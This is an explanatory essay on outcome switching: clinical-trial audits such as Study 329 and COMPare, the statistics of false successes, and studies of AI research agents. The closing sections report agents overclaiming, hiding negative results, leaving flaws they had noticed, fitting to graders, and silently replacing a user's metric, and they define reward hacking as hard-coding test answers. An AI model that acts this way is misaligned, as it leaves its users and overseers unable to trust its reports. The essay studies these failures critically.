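# Outcome switching by AI research agents: how success gets redefined mid-study, and when an agent must ask first

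## What outcome switching is and why it misleads

Outcome switching is judging a study by a different measure or threshold from the one its investigators fixed beforehand, without telling the reader. Most of what researchers know about it comes from clinical trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) reports, from its review of the literature, that roughly a third of studies depart from the registered plan on at least one main measure. The same problem now arises with research agents, which are AI systems that plan, run, analyse and write up studies with little human intervention. During a run (one complete attempt at a research task, with its logs, code and report), the agent decides what to measure and what to report, often with nobody watching.

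Study 329, a trial of antidepressants in teenagers, is a well-documented case from medicine. Starting in 1994, investigators for the drug company SmithKline Beecham randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to paroxetine (sold as Paxil), the older drug imipramine, or placebo. The protocol named two measures that would decide after eight weeks whether the drugs worked: the change in total score on the Hamilton depression scale, and the share of patients whose score had at least halved or fallen to 8 or below. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the original data and found no significant benefit on either measure. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo (P = 0.20). The protocol's secondary measures showed no significant benefit either. Yet the 2001 journal article on the trial concluded that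 paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents, and the only outcomes it reported as significant were four that were not in the protocol.

It is disputed when those four measures were added to the study. According to the company's clinical study report, they were part of an analysis plan written about two months before unblinding, when investigators learn which patient took which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues found no such plan in the report, and the company's successor, GlaxoSmithKline, had not produced one despite repeated requests. The trial's academic authors maintain that they added the measures before unblinding, because specialists had come to doubt the Hamilton scale in young patients, and that they reported them separately from the negative primary results. Even on that account, the article's conclusion rests on measures other than the trial's primary ones. The journal did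 not attach an expression of concern to the article until September 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), and its review is still open.

### Terms

The primary outcome is the one measurement investigators choose for judging whether a study succeeded. Study 329, unusually, had two. The success criterion is the value or test result that the primary outcome must reach. In a trial, this is usually a difference from placebo with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a treatment with no effect would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. The outcome record is the dated text, fixed before anyone sees results, that states the hypothesis, the primary outcome and the success criterion. A trial's protocol and registry entry serve as this record, and a time-stamped file would be enough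 for an agent.

Outcome switching means reporting a different primary outcome or success criterion from the one in the outcome record without saying so. If the report states, dates and explains the change, it is a disclosed change, not outcome switching.

A confirmatory analysis is a test that investigators fixed before they saw the data. An exploratory analysis searches the data for something to test later. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) asks researchers to declare in advance which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory, because a p-value has its usual meaning only in a confirmatory analysis. A p-value from an exploratory analysis can only suggest what to test in the next study.

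### The forms a switch takes

Prieto and colleagues list the discrepancies that reviewers find when they compare trial plans with publications. The table adapts their list, adds changed hypotheses, and gives an illustrative equivalent from machine-learning research for each discrepancy.

| Form | In a clinical trial | In machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | A primary outcome appears that the registry never listed | The headline result comes from a benchmark outside the plan |
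| Dropping | The paper omits the registered primary outcome | A planned benchmark is missing from the results |
| Promoting | A secondary outcome becomes the primary one | A side metric such as calibration replaces accuracy as the main claim |
| Demoting | The primary outcome becomes a secondary one | The planned benchmark moves to an appendix |
| Time point | The plan names 24 hours, the paper gives 1 hour | The plan names the final checkpoint, the paper gives the best one |
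| Scale or summary | A share of responders replaces a mean score | A grader model's rating replaces exact match, or the best seed replaces the average |
| Subgroup | The analysis counts different patients | The analysis uses a different data split or filters the test items |
| Threshold | The cut-off for a "responder" moves | "Five points above the baseline" becomes "above the baseline" |
| Hypothesis | The introduction predicts what the trial happened to find | A method meant to raise accuracy becomes a method for robustness |

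Anyone who compares the plan with the paper can see the first four. Changes of time point, scale, subgroup or threshold are harder to spot, because the outcome can keep its name while its definition changes. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2018 case study that applied eight definitions of the same outcome, bleeding, to the data from one randomised trial. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. A plan that named only "bleeding" would have allowed the trial to be reported as showing either strong evidence of benefit or no evidence of it.

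Including a few patients whom the protocol excludes can be enough to make a result statistically significant. In a trial of the antidepressant citalopram in young people, nine participants took the drug unblinded by mistake. The protocol excluded such patients from the efficacy analysis, but the published analysis included eight of them and gave p = 0.038 on the primary outcome. Without those eight, according to the critics in *Duty to Warn*, the value was 0.052.

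Rewriting the hypothesis is called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, distinguish it from p-hacking, in which the researcher keeps one hypothesis and varies the analysis until the result is significant. They concede that the border is unclear. Trying several outcome measures counts as p-hacking if they all measure the same thing, but it becomes closer to HARKing the less alike the things they measure are.

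Machine-learning experiments leave a lot of room for outcome switching. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, under 2,430 combinations of settings, including model, system prompt, question content and outlier rule. Some combinations showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Testing another configuration in such work takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas adding an arm to a human trial means recruiting more people.

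### How choosing among measures creates false successes

Suppose an agent evaluates a training method that in truth does nothing. A test at the 5% level wrongly reports an effect one time in twenty, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.95. If the agent tests k independent measures, meaning that the result on one carries no information about the others, then all k come out negative with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false success is the remainder:

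P(at least one false success) = 1 − 0.95^k

With two measures, the chance of at least one false positive is 9.8%. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the figure as "about 10 percent" in a passage reproduced by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. With five measures, the chance is 22.6%. Three metrics, three time windows and two subsets of the data are an ordinary set of options, but they combine to make 18 tests. If those tests are independent, the chance rises to 60.3%.

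Measures within one study are rarely independent, though. A patient whose mood improves on one scale tends to improve on another, and a model that does well on one coding benchmark tends to do well on the next. For correlated measures, *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* uses the joint probability that all the tests stay below the cut-off, instead of the product 0.95^k. Correlation lowers the false-success rate because overlapping measures offer fewer separate chances of a lucky result.

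*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulation to estimate how much a choice of outcomes raises the false-positive rate. It generated 15,000 samples with no real effect, each with two groups of 20 observations and two outcome measures correlated at 0.5. It ran three t tests on each sample, one for each measure and one for their average. At least one test reached p < 0.05 in 9.5% of samples. Three independent tests would have given 14.3%, but these tests overlapped, which lowered the rate. If the two measures were perfectly correlated, all three tests would give the same result and the rate would be 5%.

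Wegener, Pek and Fabrigar (2024), in *Accumulating evidence across studies*, later reran the simulation and got a false-positive rate of 9.54%. Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated up to ten measures and found rates of roughly 40% when the measures were uncorrelated, in line with the formula, and lower rates as correlation rose. Larger samples did not reduce the rate in either set of simulations. The 60.3% for 18 crossed tests is therefore too high for most real studies, where the same patients or test items recur across many of the cells, but collecting more data will not bring the rate back to 5%.

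Researchers can also combine the choice of measure with other freedoms. Simmons and colleagues let their simulated researcher add ten observations per group after a disappointing test, choose whether to control for gender, and choose whether to drop one of three experimental conditions. Combined with the choice of measure, these options raised the false-positive rate to 60.7%. Simmons and colleagues then used this kind of flexibility in an experiment with real students. Participants who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their own dates of birth, than those who heard a different song (p = 0.040). The full account, later in the paper, includes a third song, about a dozen other questions and checks for significance after every ten or so participants. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), the same three researchers recalled that people in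 their field, themselves included, had thought dropping measures was about as serious as jaywalking until simulations showed how much damage it did.

Wegener and colleagues point out that these figures describe single studies. When two studies had to use the same choice of measure and both reach significance in the same direction, the false-success rate in the two-measure case fell to 0.31%. This is a good argument for repeating a surprising result with the measure held fixed. The argument is weaker if researchers run many studies and leave out the failures, which is easy when a study takes only a few hours of computation.

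Much machine-learning research reports a score with no significance test, and there the same inflation raises the reported score. If ten variants of a model are equally good, their measured scores differ only by noise. When that noise is independent and normally distributed, the best of the ten scores will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the variants' shared true mean. If each variant truly answers 70% of questions correctly and is tested on its own random draw of 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of a measured score is about 1.4 percentage points, so the best variant will score about 72.2%. On a fresh set of questions, it will fall back to around 70%.

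| Independent measures or variants | Chance of at least one false success at 5% | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 1.54 |
| 18 | 60.3% | 1.82 |

### Reward hacking, fabrication and exploration

Reward hacking means raising a fixed score without doing the work the score was meant to measure. For example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might write the expected answers straight into the code. Comparing the outcome record with the report won't reveal this, because both use the same measure, tests passed, so a reviewer has to look at how the agent earned the score. With outcome switching, the work may be sound, and the comparison exposes the switch. The two overlap when an agent edits the scoring script, which changes the score's definition but not its name. If the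 edit isn't reported, the run contains a switch, whatever else is wrong with it.

Outcome switching does not require fabrication, which is the invention or alteration of data. The students in the Beatles experiment existed and gave those answers, and the statistical tests were legitimate. Switching does not require bad intent either. Simmons and colleagues blame ambiguity about the right analysis combined with the wish for a result, which lets honest people persuade themselves that the option that worked was the proper one all along. Accurate numbers and working code therefore give a reviewer no evidence against a switch.

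Exploration and outcome switching involve the same searching but differ in how it is reported. Simmons and colleagues want researchers to explore, as long as they either report the search as a search or then exactly repeat the design and analysis that worked. An agent that tries 18 combinations is exploring if it lists all 18, but switching if it reports one of them as the test it had planned.

### Why a change can be right

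Plans sometimes need to change because they contain mistakes. A measuring instrument may be unreliable, or a benchmark's key may have wrong answers, and sticking to the plan would then mean reporting a number known to be poor. Study 329 had proper amendments. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers looked at scores from 189 patients without breaking the blind, found that they varied less than assumed, and cut the recruitment target to 275. The protocol records that change, but it never included the four extra outcomes, and the investigators did not submit them to the institutional review board. Prieto and colleagues hold that a discrepancy between plan and paper does not prove bias, and that a reader needs to know when and why the plan changed and whether the investigators had already seen results by group.

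Timing matters because the 5% error rate applies to the whole procedure that leads to the reported test. An investigator who picks one of 18 measures at random, before seeing any results, still runs a 5% risk of a false success. The risk climbs towards 60% only when the investigator uses the results to choose. For the same reason, a change made without knowledge of the results adds little risk, even if it comes late.

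Disclosure lets readers allow for the inflation, though it cannot undo it once results have guided the choice. A reader who knows that there were 18 tests can require a p-value below 0.05/18, or about 0.003, before believing any one of them. A reader who sees only one test has no reason to apply that stricter threshold. *Efficacy of Preventing Relapse Evaluated by a Multicenter Randomized Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Withdrawal Study of Escitalopram* describes a trial in Japanese adolescents that narrowly missed significance on its primary test of time to relapse (p = 0.051). A second test, more sensitive to early relapses, gave p = 0.044. The investigators reported the first test as the primary result and labelled the second post hoc, so a reader can take the second as a hint that the drug may delay early relapse. If they had reported only the second test, the trial would have looked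 successful.

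## What audits of clinical trials found

When a paper doesn't report a change of outcome, a reader can find the change only by comparing the paper with the outcome record. Researchers have done this for thousands of trials. They usually find that the primary outcome changed in between a fifth and a half of them, and that few of the papers mention the change. It is harder to establish whether the changes amount to bias.

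### How an audit works

An auditor first has to work out what the investigators planned before the trial began. For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), working as a team at Oxford, looked for a protocol dated before the start of the trial, or a later version with a change log that let them reconstruct the original outcomes. If neither was public, they used the trial's registry entry. Investigators can edit these entries, so the team took the last archived version from before the start date.

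They then listed every planned outcome and searched the paper and its appendices for each one. They ignored differences in wording but counted the same measure at two time points, such as symptoms at four weeks and at twelve weeks, as two outcomes. They also listed outcomes that appeared in the paper but not in the plan. If the paper disclosed a change, they scored the outcome as correctly reported. At least three people checked each trial, and an assessment took one to seven hours.

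Most auditors sort the discrepancies by the forms listed earlier, and some then ask whether the change helped the trial look successful. In *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022) counted a discrepancy as favouring significance if it introduced a primary outcome with p below 0.05, or if it dropped or demoted one with p of 0.05 or more. They reversed the test for side effects, because a new safety outcome makes a drug look better when it shows no significant difference. If the trial's paper gives no result for a dropped outcome, the auditor often cannot tell whether the change helped the trial look successful.

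### How often primary outcomes change

The first large comparison predates the routine use of public registries. In *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues took trials that the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995, and compared their protocols with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, the investigators had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. Of the 49 trialists who answered a survey from Chan and colleagues, 42 denied that their trial had unreported outcomes, despite clear evidence that it did.

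After medical journals began to require trial registration in 2005, auditors could compare published outcomes with registry entries instead of ethics committee files. In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues checked the registry entries for 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology published in leading journals. Only 147 had been registered before the trial ended with a clear primary outcome. Of these, 46 (31%) had discrepancies between the registered and published outcomes. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 such audits, including this one, and also found a median discrepancy rate of 31%. Excluding one audit that had only a single trial to compare, the results ranged from discrepancies in none of 66 trials to 23 of 25.

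Other audits have covered different parts of the medical literature. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, examined cancer-drug trials whose primary outcome was a surrogate, such as the time until a tumour grows, which may or may not predict how long patients live. Of the 39 trials with a switch, 11 had registered a clinical outcome but published a surrogate one. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* (2015) covers a field outside mainstream medicine, and *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* (2015) covers five leading journals. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) uses a random sample from medical databases, limited to trials with a clear, prospective registry entry. *Discrepancies between pre-specified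 and reported primary outcomes* (2024) covers gastroenterology and hepatology journals.

In *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022) could compare the registry entry with the report for 212 drug trials, and they found outcome switching in 104. In 39 of these, the primary outcome had changed completely. Other changes were narrower. One trial registered patients' clinical status at day 7 but reported it at day 15. Only 16 of the 104 reports gave a reason for the change. Kapp and colleagues suggest that investigators were learning quickly about a new disease and may have needed to revise their plans. That could account for many of the changes, but it does not explain why the other 88 reports gave no reason for them.

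| Audit | Trials compared | Share with a primary-outcome discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Danish trials approved in 1994–1995 | 62% |
| Mathieu and colleagues | 147 in three specialties | 31% |
| *Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* | 137 in five leading journals | 18% |
| *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* | 71 of acupuncture | 45% |
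| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado | 216 of cancer drugs | 18% |
| *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* | 389 from a random sample | 33% |
| Pellat and colleagues | 101 of colorectal cancer | 23% |
| Kapp and colleagues | 212 of COVID-19 drugs | 49% |
| *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* | 285 in gastroenterology and hepatology | 27% |

The overall rate of primary-outcome discrepancies has changed little. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis of 89 articles that found them in about a third of studies (confidence interval 29% to 37%).

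### Why the rates differ

Part of the spread comes from which version of the registry entry the auditor uses. Eighteen of the 27 audits that Jones and colleagues reviewed used the version current on the day of the search, and their median rate was 26%. Six audits could isolate trials registered in advance and compare the paper with the originally planned outcome. Their median was 41%, which Jones and colleagues consider the more informative estimate. They infer that investigators often edit the entry afterwards to match the paper, which hides the discrepancy from anyone who reads only the current version.

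The reported rate depends just as much on what an audit counts as a switch. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado included minor switches, such as a reworded outcome or a reordered list of several primary outcomes. These made up 19 of their 39 cases, and excluding them lowers the rate from 18% to 9%. In the COVID-19 audit, 21 trials had changed only the time frame or the metric, and excluding them lowers the rate from 49% to 39%. Including secondary outcomes raises the rate. In the five-journal audit of 2015, it was 18% for primary outcomes and 64% for the rest. A 2024 audit of stroke trials, which Prieto and colleagues describe, examined outcomes of every rank and found selective reporting in 72 of 82 trials.

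Most auditors exclude trials with vague registry entries. Across the audits that Jones and colleagues reviewed, a median of 15% of entries left the primary outcome undefined or unclear, and in one audit the figure was 48%. The 2019 random sample lost 74 of its 559 trials this way, and another 92 because the investigators had registered them only after completion. The published rates therefore leave out trials without a usable record, where a vague plan would have made switching easier and detection impossible.

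Differences between fields and sponsors are difficult to separate from differences in method. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado found that trials funded by industry had much lower odds of a switch than those funded by non-profits (adjusted odds ratio 0.22). They suggest that companies plan their trials better, but also that companies may leave unfavourable trials unpublished, which would remove those trials from the count. Only one of the nine earlier audits that compared funding sources had found an advantage for industry.

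### COMPare: writing to the journals

Most auditors publish a rate of misreporting without following up on individual papers, but the COMPare team wanted to see what would happen if they reported each misreported trial to the journal that had published it. Between 19 October and 30 November 2015, they assessed all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting guideline that requires papers to declare and explain any change of outcome made after the trial began.

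The team found undeclared discrepancies in 58 trials (87%), though one missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to be counted. The trial papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. Thirteen trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome altogether. The papers also included 365 outcomes that were not in the trials' plans, without declaring them as new.

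For each of the 58 trials, the team sent a short letter based on a template. Each letter listed the discrepancies without commenting on motive or harm to patients. The journals published 23 of them.

| Journal | Trials assessed | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, 2 of them also in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
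| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and lacked the space for every outcome. They added that interested readers could compare the paper with the registry and protocol. *JAMA*'s editors said that errors in a registry were a matter for the people who ran it, and complained that the letters were repetitive and short on detail. *JAMA* published none of the letters, even after the team rewrote the later ones to fix this. Goldacre and colleagues respond to the argument about space by pointing out that the papers included an average of more than five unplanned outcomes each.

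The *Annals* editors argued their case most fully, writing that in their experience planned outcomes can be poor or wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also posted a comment under four of the five letters warning readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate reflection of trial quality. Goldacre and colleagues answered that they objected only to undeclared changes. *The Lancet*'s editors left the replies to the trial authors. The *BMJ* issued the only formal correction to a trial's reported outcomes, for a study of computerised therapy.

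Part of the dispute was factual. The *New England Journal* gave reporters a document claiming six errors in COMPare's assessment of one hepatitis C trial. One alleged error concerned a planned test for the virus four weeks after treatment ended. The editors said the paper reported this result, but the result they cited came from the fourth week of a twelve-week treatment. Goldacre and colleagues reject all six claims, and acknowledge two errors of their own among 756 discrepancies. They were a party to the dispute, but they published their coding sheets so that others could check their assessments.

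In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyse the replies from trial authors. Twenty teams responded to the 23 published letters. Eight acknowledged a specific discrepancy, most of them with caveats. One team explained that it had left a planned outcome, assisted vaginal delivery, out of its analysis plan by mistake. Three others apologised instead for not updating the registry to match the paper, but that would have hidden the discrepancy without telling readers about the change.

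### Which way the changes point

COMPare did not test whether the changes made the treatments look better. Mathieu and colleagues had tried to, but could judge only 23 of their 46 discrepancies, of which 19 favoured a significant result. The direction of the other 23 is unknown, so the share among all 46 could be anywhere from 41% to 91%. In the colorectal cancer audit, 6 of the 16 switches that could be assessed favoured a significant result. Jones and colleagues found a median share of 50% across eight audits, which they think is an underestimate because so many changes could not be judged.

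These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would produce. Suppose that half of all outcomes are significant, close to the 49% of primary outcomes in the five-journal audit of 2015, and that investigators swap one primary outcome for another without looking at either result. Under the rule that Pellat and colleagues used, a swap favours significance unless a non-significant outcome replaces a significant one. If the two results are independent, that happens a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of these blind swaps would be counted as favouring significance. For a simple addition or omission, the figure would be half. If the other auditors used similar rules, 19 of 23 is suggestive but not decisive, and 6 of 16 gives no sign of bias.

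Better evidence comes from comparing how trials report significant and non-significant outcomes. Prieto and colleagues summarise research in which the odds of complete reporting were between 2.2 and 4.7 times as high for significant outcomes as for non-significant ones. A 2025 study in the same review found suspected biased outcome reporting in 138 of 287 trials, and significant outcomes were more than three times as likely to be reported. In the stroke audit, negative findings were associated with omitting or demoting outcomes, and positive findings with adding or promoting them. Careless record-keeping would not produce this pattern, because a clerical error is as likely to lose a significant result as a non-significant one.

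Changes to primary outcomes are also associated with more impressive results. Prieto and colleagues report that, in the 2019 random sample, trials that changed their primary outcome had larger treatment effects than trials that didn't. They also cite an analysis of 13,238 completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, which linked changes made after a trial had finished to significant primary outcomes. These associations don't show why any particular team made its change, but together with the reporting odds, they make it likely that results influence which outcomes get published across the literature as a whole.

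### What a single discrepancy proves

That pattern does not establish wrongdoing in any one trial, and trialists have offered several innocent explanations. Some had changed the plan properly but recorded the change somewhere the auditor did not look. The investigators of PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for resistant high blood pressure, told COMPare that before unblinding they had signed a detailed analysis plan and listed every reported outcome on ClinicalTrials.gov. Goldacre and colleagues replied that under CONSORT, trialists should disclose any change made after the trial begins, and that this trial's registry entries and protocol contained conflicting sets of outcomes.

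Both sides can be right. If the investigators fixed their outcomes while blinded, the choice added little risk of a false success. COMPare's finding would still stand, because it concerns what the paper disclosed, not whether the result was biased. But a reader of the paper cannot tell a blinded amendment from a change made after seeing the results.

The *Annals* editors said that registries are often out of date and that they relied on protocols instead. Outsiders can check a trial against its protocol only if they can read it, and none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before its start. Across all five journals, only 29 of 67 trials did. One *Annals* paper listed its protocol as available on request, but when the COMPare team requested it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. The journal then corrected the availability statement.

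Imprecise registry entries, such as one that names only "bleeding", can also create discrepancies when nobody changed an outcome. Pellat and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, and the 2024 gastroenterology audit excluded 27 of 312 registered trials for imprecision, so the headline rates from these audits do not depend on such entries. Goldacre and colleagues think a trial's paper should state that its outcomes were inadequately specified, because they see a similar risk of bias in a vague entry and an undeclared switch.

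Other authors said they had made simple errors. One team complained that COMPare was catching researchers who had "simply made minor errors of omission in their registry entries". Another said that its investigators had no interest in the result beyond answering a scientific question. Goldacre and colleagues accept that much misreporting is probably not deliberate, and they accused nobody in their letters. They worry that if a journal tolerates honest omissions, dishonest ones will go unnoticed, because the two look identical in print. To judge a particular trial, a reader needs to know the result for the original outcome and when the outcome was changed.

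Auditors who judged the risk of bias directly, instead of counting mismatches, produced a more reassuring estimate. Prieto and colleagues describe a study of 600 trials from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. The researchers found a registry record or protocol for only 123 trials, and the other 477 could not be assessed. They judged 110 of the 123 to be free of bias in reporting the primary outcome, and six to be at high risk. Serious bias may be much rarer than discrepancies, at least among well-documented trials.

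### What registration changed

Registration let outsiders detect outcome switching. Chan and colleagues had needed access to an ethics committee's files, but the COMPare team could check a trial within weeks of publication using mostly public documents. Registration may also have discouraged some switching. In the acupuncture audit, the discrepancy rate was 34% in journals that required registration and 58% in those that did not (P = 0.048), though stricter journals may attract better-run trials. The fall from 62% in the Danish protocols to about a third in later audits is weaker evidence of this effect, because protocols are usually more detailed than registry entries and so give auditors more to compare.

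Many investigators still register trials late. In a later study led by An-Wen Chan, 61% of 113 trials with protocols approved in 2007 were registered within a month of starting, according to HealthExec, a trade news site. Among the COVID-19 trials, 56% were registered before recruitment began. In the colorectal cancer audit, 49 of 101 trials were registered after they had started, when the investigators could already have seen some data.

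Registration has not made disclosure routine either. None of the 23 colorectal cancer trials with a switched outcome mentioned the change in the paper. Editors and reviewers could ask about such changes, but they seldom compare a manuscript with its registry entry. Kapp and colleagues followed 78 COVID-19 trials from preprint to journal and were able to compare the primary outcomes in both versions with the registry for 69 of them. Peer review corrected none of the switches, and only one team added an explanation.

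## What research agents do to their own measures of success

An auditor of clinical trials can compare a paper with its registry entry, but research agents mostly leave no such record of what they planned to measure. Researchers therefore tend to ask whether an agent's measure suited the question, and rarely whether the agent kept to its planned measure. A run can end up with the wrong measure because the agent chose a poor one while planning and stuck to it, decided what to report after seeing the results, or started from a sound instruction and lost track of it during a long run. Outcome switching requires an unreported departure from the plan, and few studies isolate it.

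### Poor measures chosen at the start

Choosing the wrong measure at the outset seems to be common. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks to eight AI systems, each a language model paired with software that lets it run code and edit files. Each system attempted each task once without human help, which produced a collection of 800 runs that the researchers call AutoResearchEval. For 70 of the tasks, they took a published paper, gave the agent its background and its open question, and withheld its findings. The other 30 had an explicit score to beat. An AI judge then went through the logs, code, data and report of every run and matched the faults it found to a list of 45 patterns. Six of them bear on measures of success:

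| Pattern | What it covers | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected self-awareness | The agent's own review names a severe flaw, but the agent does not fix it | 82.5% |
| Overclaiming | The report exaggerates findings or conceals negative results | 78.1% |
| Metric misalignment | The chosen measure does not reflect the research objective | 68.1% |
| Unfalsifiable hypothesis | The experiment could not have counted against the hypothesis | 44.6% |
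| Grader-fitting and data leakage | The agent tunes its work to the test, or cherry-picks results | 10.1% |
| Goal drift | The agent strays gradually from the original objective | 7.8% |

Metric misalignment varied little between systems, from 64 to 74 runs in every 100. Fei and colleagues illustrate it with a task whose source paper had reported a root-mean-square error, which measures how far a model's predictions fall from the observed values. To calculate it, a researcher subtracts each observed value from its prediction, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root:

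RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted − observed)² ]

The task called for the error between predictions and observations, but the agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, made no predictions. It used data on digital technology adoption by small and medium-sized British firms to compare the share of adopters in each size class with the share in the next. Its headline result was a gap of 24 percentage points. Fei and colleagues found the work clean and honest, and the agent corrected its own assumption that the size classes were equally large. But a prediction error cannot be calculated from an adoption gap. The run scored 0.05, where a full match earns 1.

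This was not outcome switching, because the agent chose the adoption gap while planning and then reported it. The agent may not have been at fault either, because the instructions required agents to name the quantity they had computed in the source paper's own terms but did not specify what that quantity was. A second agent, running GLM-5.2, also studied adoption on this task and produced no measure of prediction error. When two different models misread a question in the same way, the question's wording is a likely cause. Fei and colleagues write that the second agent silently abandoned the prediction task, but this description is harsh because nobody had told the agent about that task.

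In other runs the agent knew the better measure but didn't use it. On a task about international trade, Claude Sonnet 5 found the source paper, noted that its design was replicable, and described its main measure, an index of how far a country specialises in particular exports. It computed China's share of the value added in two industries instead. The run still received full marks because its conclusion was in the same direction as the paper's. A supervisor who checked only the conclusion would have had no reason to look at the measure.

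A success criterion can also be wrong from the start. One agent set out to show that the convergence of three technologies was an emerging research field rather than an established one. Under its criterion, the hypothesis would fail only if more than half of the papers in its collection covered all three technologies and those papers also had a mature core. About 0.67% of the collection covered all three. An agent could write such a criterion into an outcome record, follow it exactly and still learn nothing, because no plausible result would have counted as failure.

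Agents can also defend measures that their own data undermine. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) had coding agents search a physics simulation for a quantity that identifies particles. In one test, all five agents received a partly misleading hint and rejected the false part based on the evidence, but one justified its chosen quantity with physics that contradicted its own data.

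Fei and colleagues note that goal drift is rare and that most misaligned measures were wrong from the start. The 68.1% therefore mainly reflects how often agents planned poorly or were poorly briefed, so it isn't comparable to the third of clinical trials whose primary outcome changed.

### Flaws that agents found and left in place

In the most frequent pattern, an agent spots a problem with a result but reports the result anyway. One agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast the energy load of heating and cooling systems better than a neural network. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything, explaining under 8% of the variation in the data when the agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical. The agent wrote in its self-review that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable", yet it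 still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. Fei and colleagues estimate that a one-line change would have fixed the comparison.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping that agents will police their own measures, though the task instructions partly explain it. On the open-ended tasks, the agent had to reread its report as a sceptical reviewer and append a section naming the single weakest point, but it was not told to fix that point. An agent could therefore follow the instructions exactly and still deliver a report with a serious flaw that it described at the end but never corrected. The instructions did require the agent to hedge its conclusion honestly when the evidence was weak, so it is fair to fault the agents for leaving their headline claims unqualified.

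The judge's instructions probably also inflated the rates. Fei and colleagues asked it for 25 to 40 distinct problems per run. A checking program normally required at least 28, including at least three about planning and three about self-review. When an analysis failed the check, the judge had to try again and find at least five more problems than before. The researchers allowed shorter lists for runs that ended early or had one fatal bug, but not for sound runs. A second pass then matched each problem to a pattern, or to none. Only six patterns cover planning, and metric misalignment is one of them, so a judge that had to find three planning problems was likely to criticize the measure even when it was tolerable. On average, the analyses recorded about 16 patterns per run.

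Fei and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 50 runs. Experts confirmed 85% of the patterns it flagged, and it caught 81% of the patterns they had found. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75. That is respectable, but the researchers had used the same 50 runs to refine the definitions of the patterns. They also give no agreement figures for individual patterns, so the judge's error rate on metric misalignment is unknown. Fei and colleagues call their frequencies indicative, and they have less confidence in patterns that require a judgement about the agent's reasoning, including the one at 82.5%. The figures support the claim that both faults are widespread in these systems, but they are not precise enough to distinguish 68% from, say, 50%.

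### Results chosen after the scores came in

Controlled experiments show selection more clearly, because the researcher decides what the system can choose from. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a research task into a finished paper. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. The system had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, such as accepting only strings with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Luo and colleagues then built a separate experiment for each kind of misconduct and varied one factor at a time.

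Luo and colleagues tested for misuse of metrics with a task that several measures would suit and a controlled set of candidates, so a system could have reported whichever measure gave its method the best score. They found no evidence that either system did this. The choices were arbitrary and depended on the order in which the task description listed the metrics, so a supervisor who lists three acceptable metrics has in effect chosen the first or left the choice to chance. The systems also sometimes replaced a metric that the user had specified with another one. If the system's paper does not mention the replacement, that is outcome switching, because the user's instruction was the outcome record.

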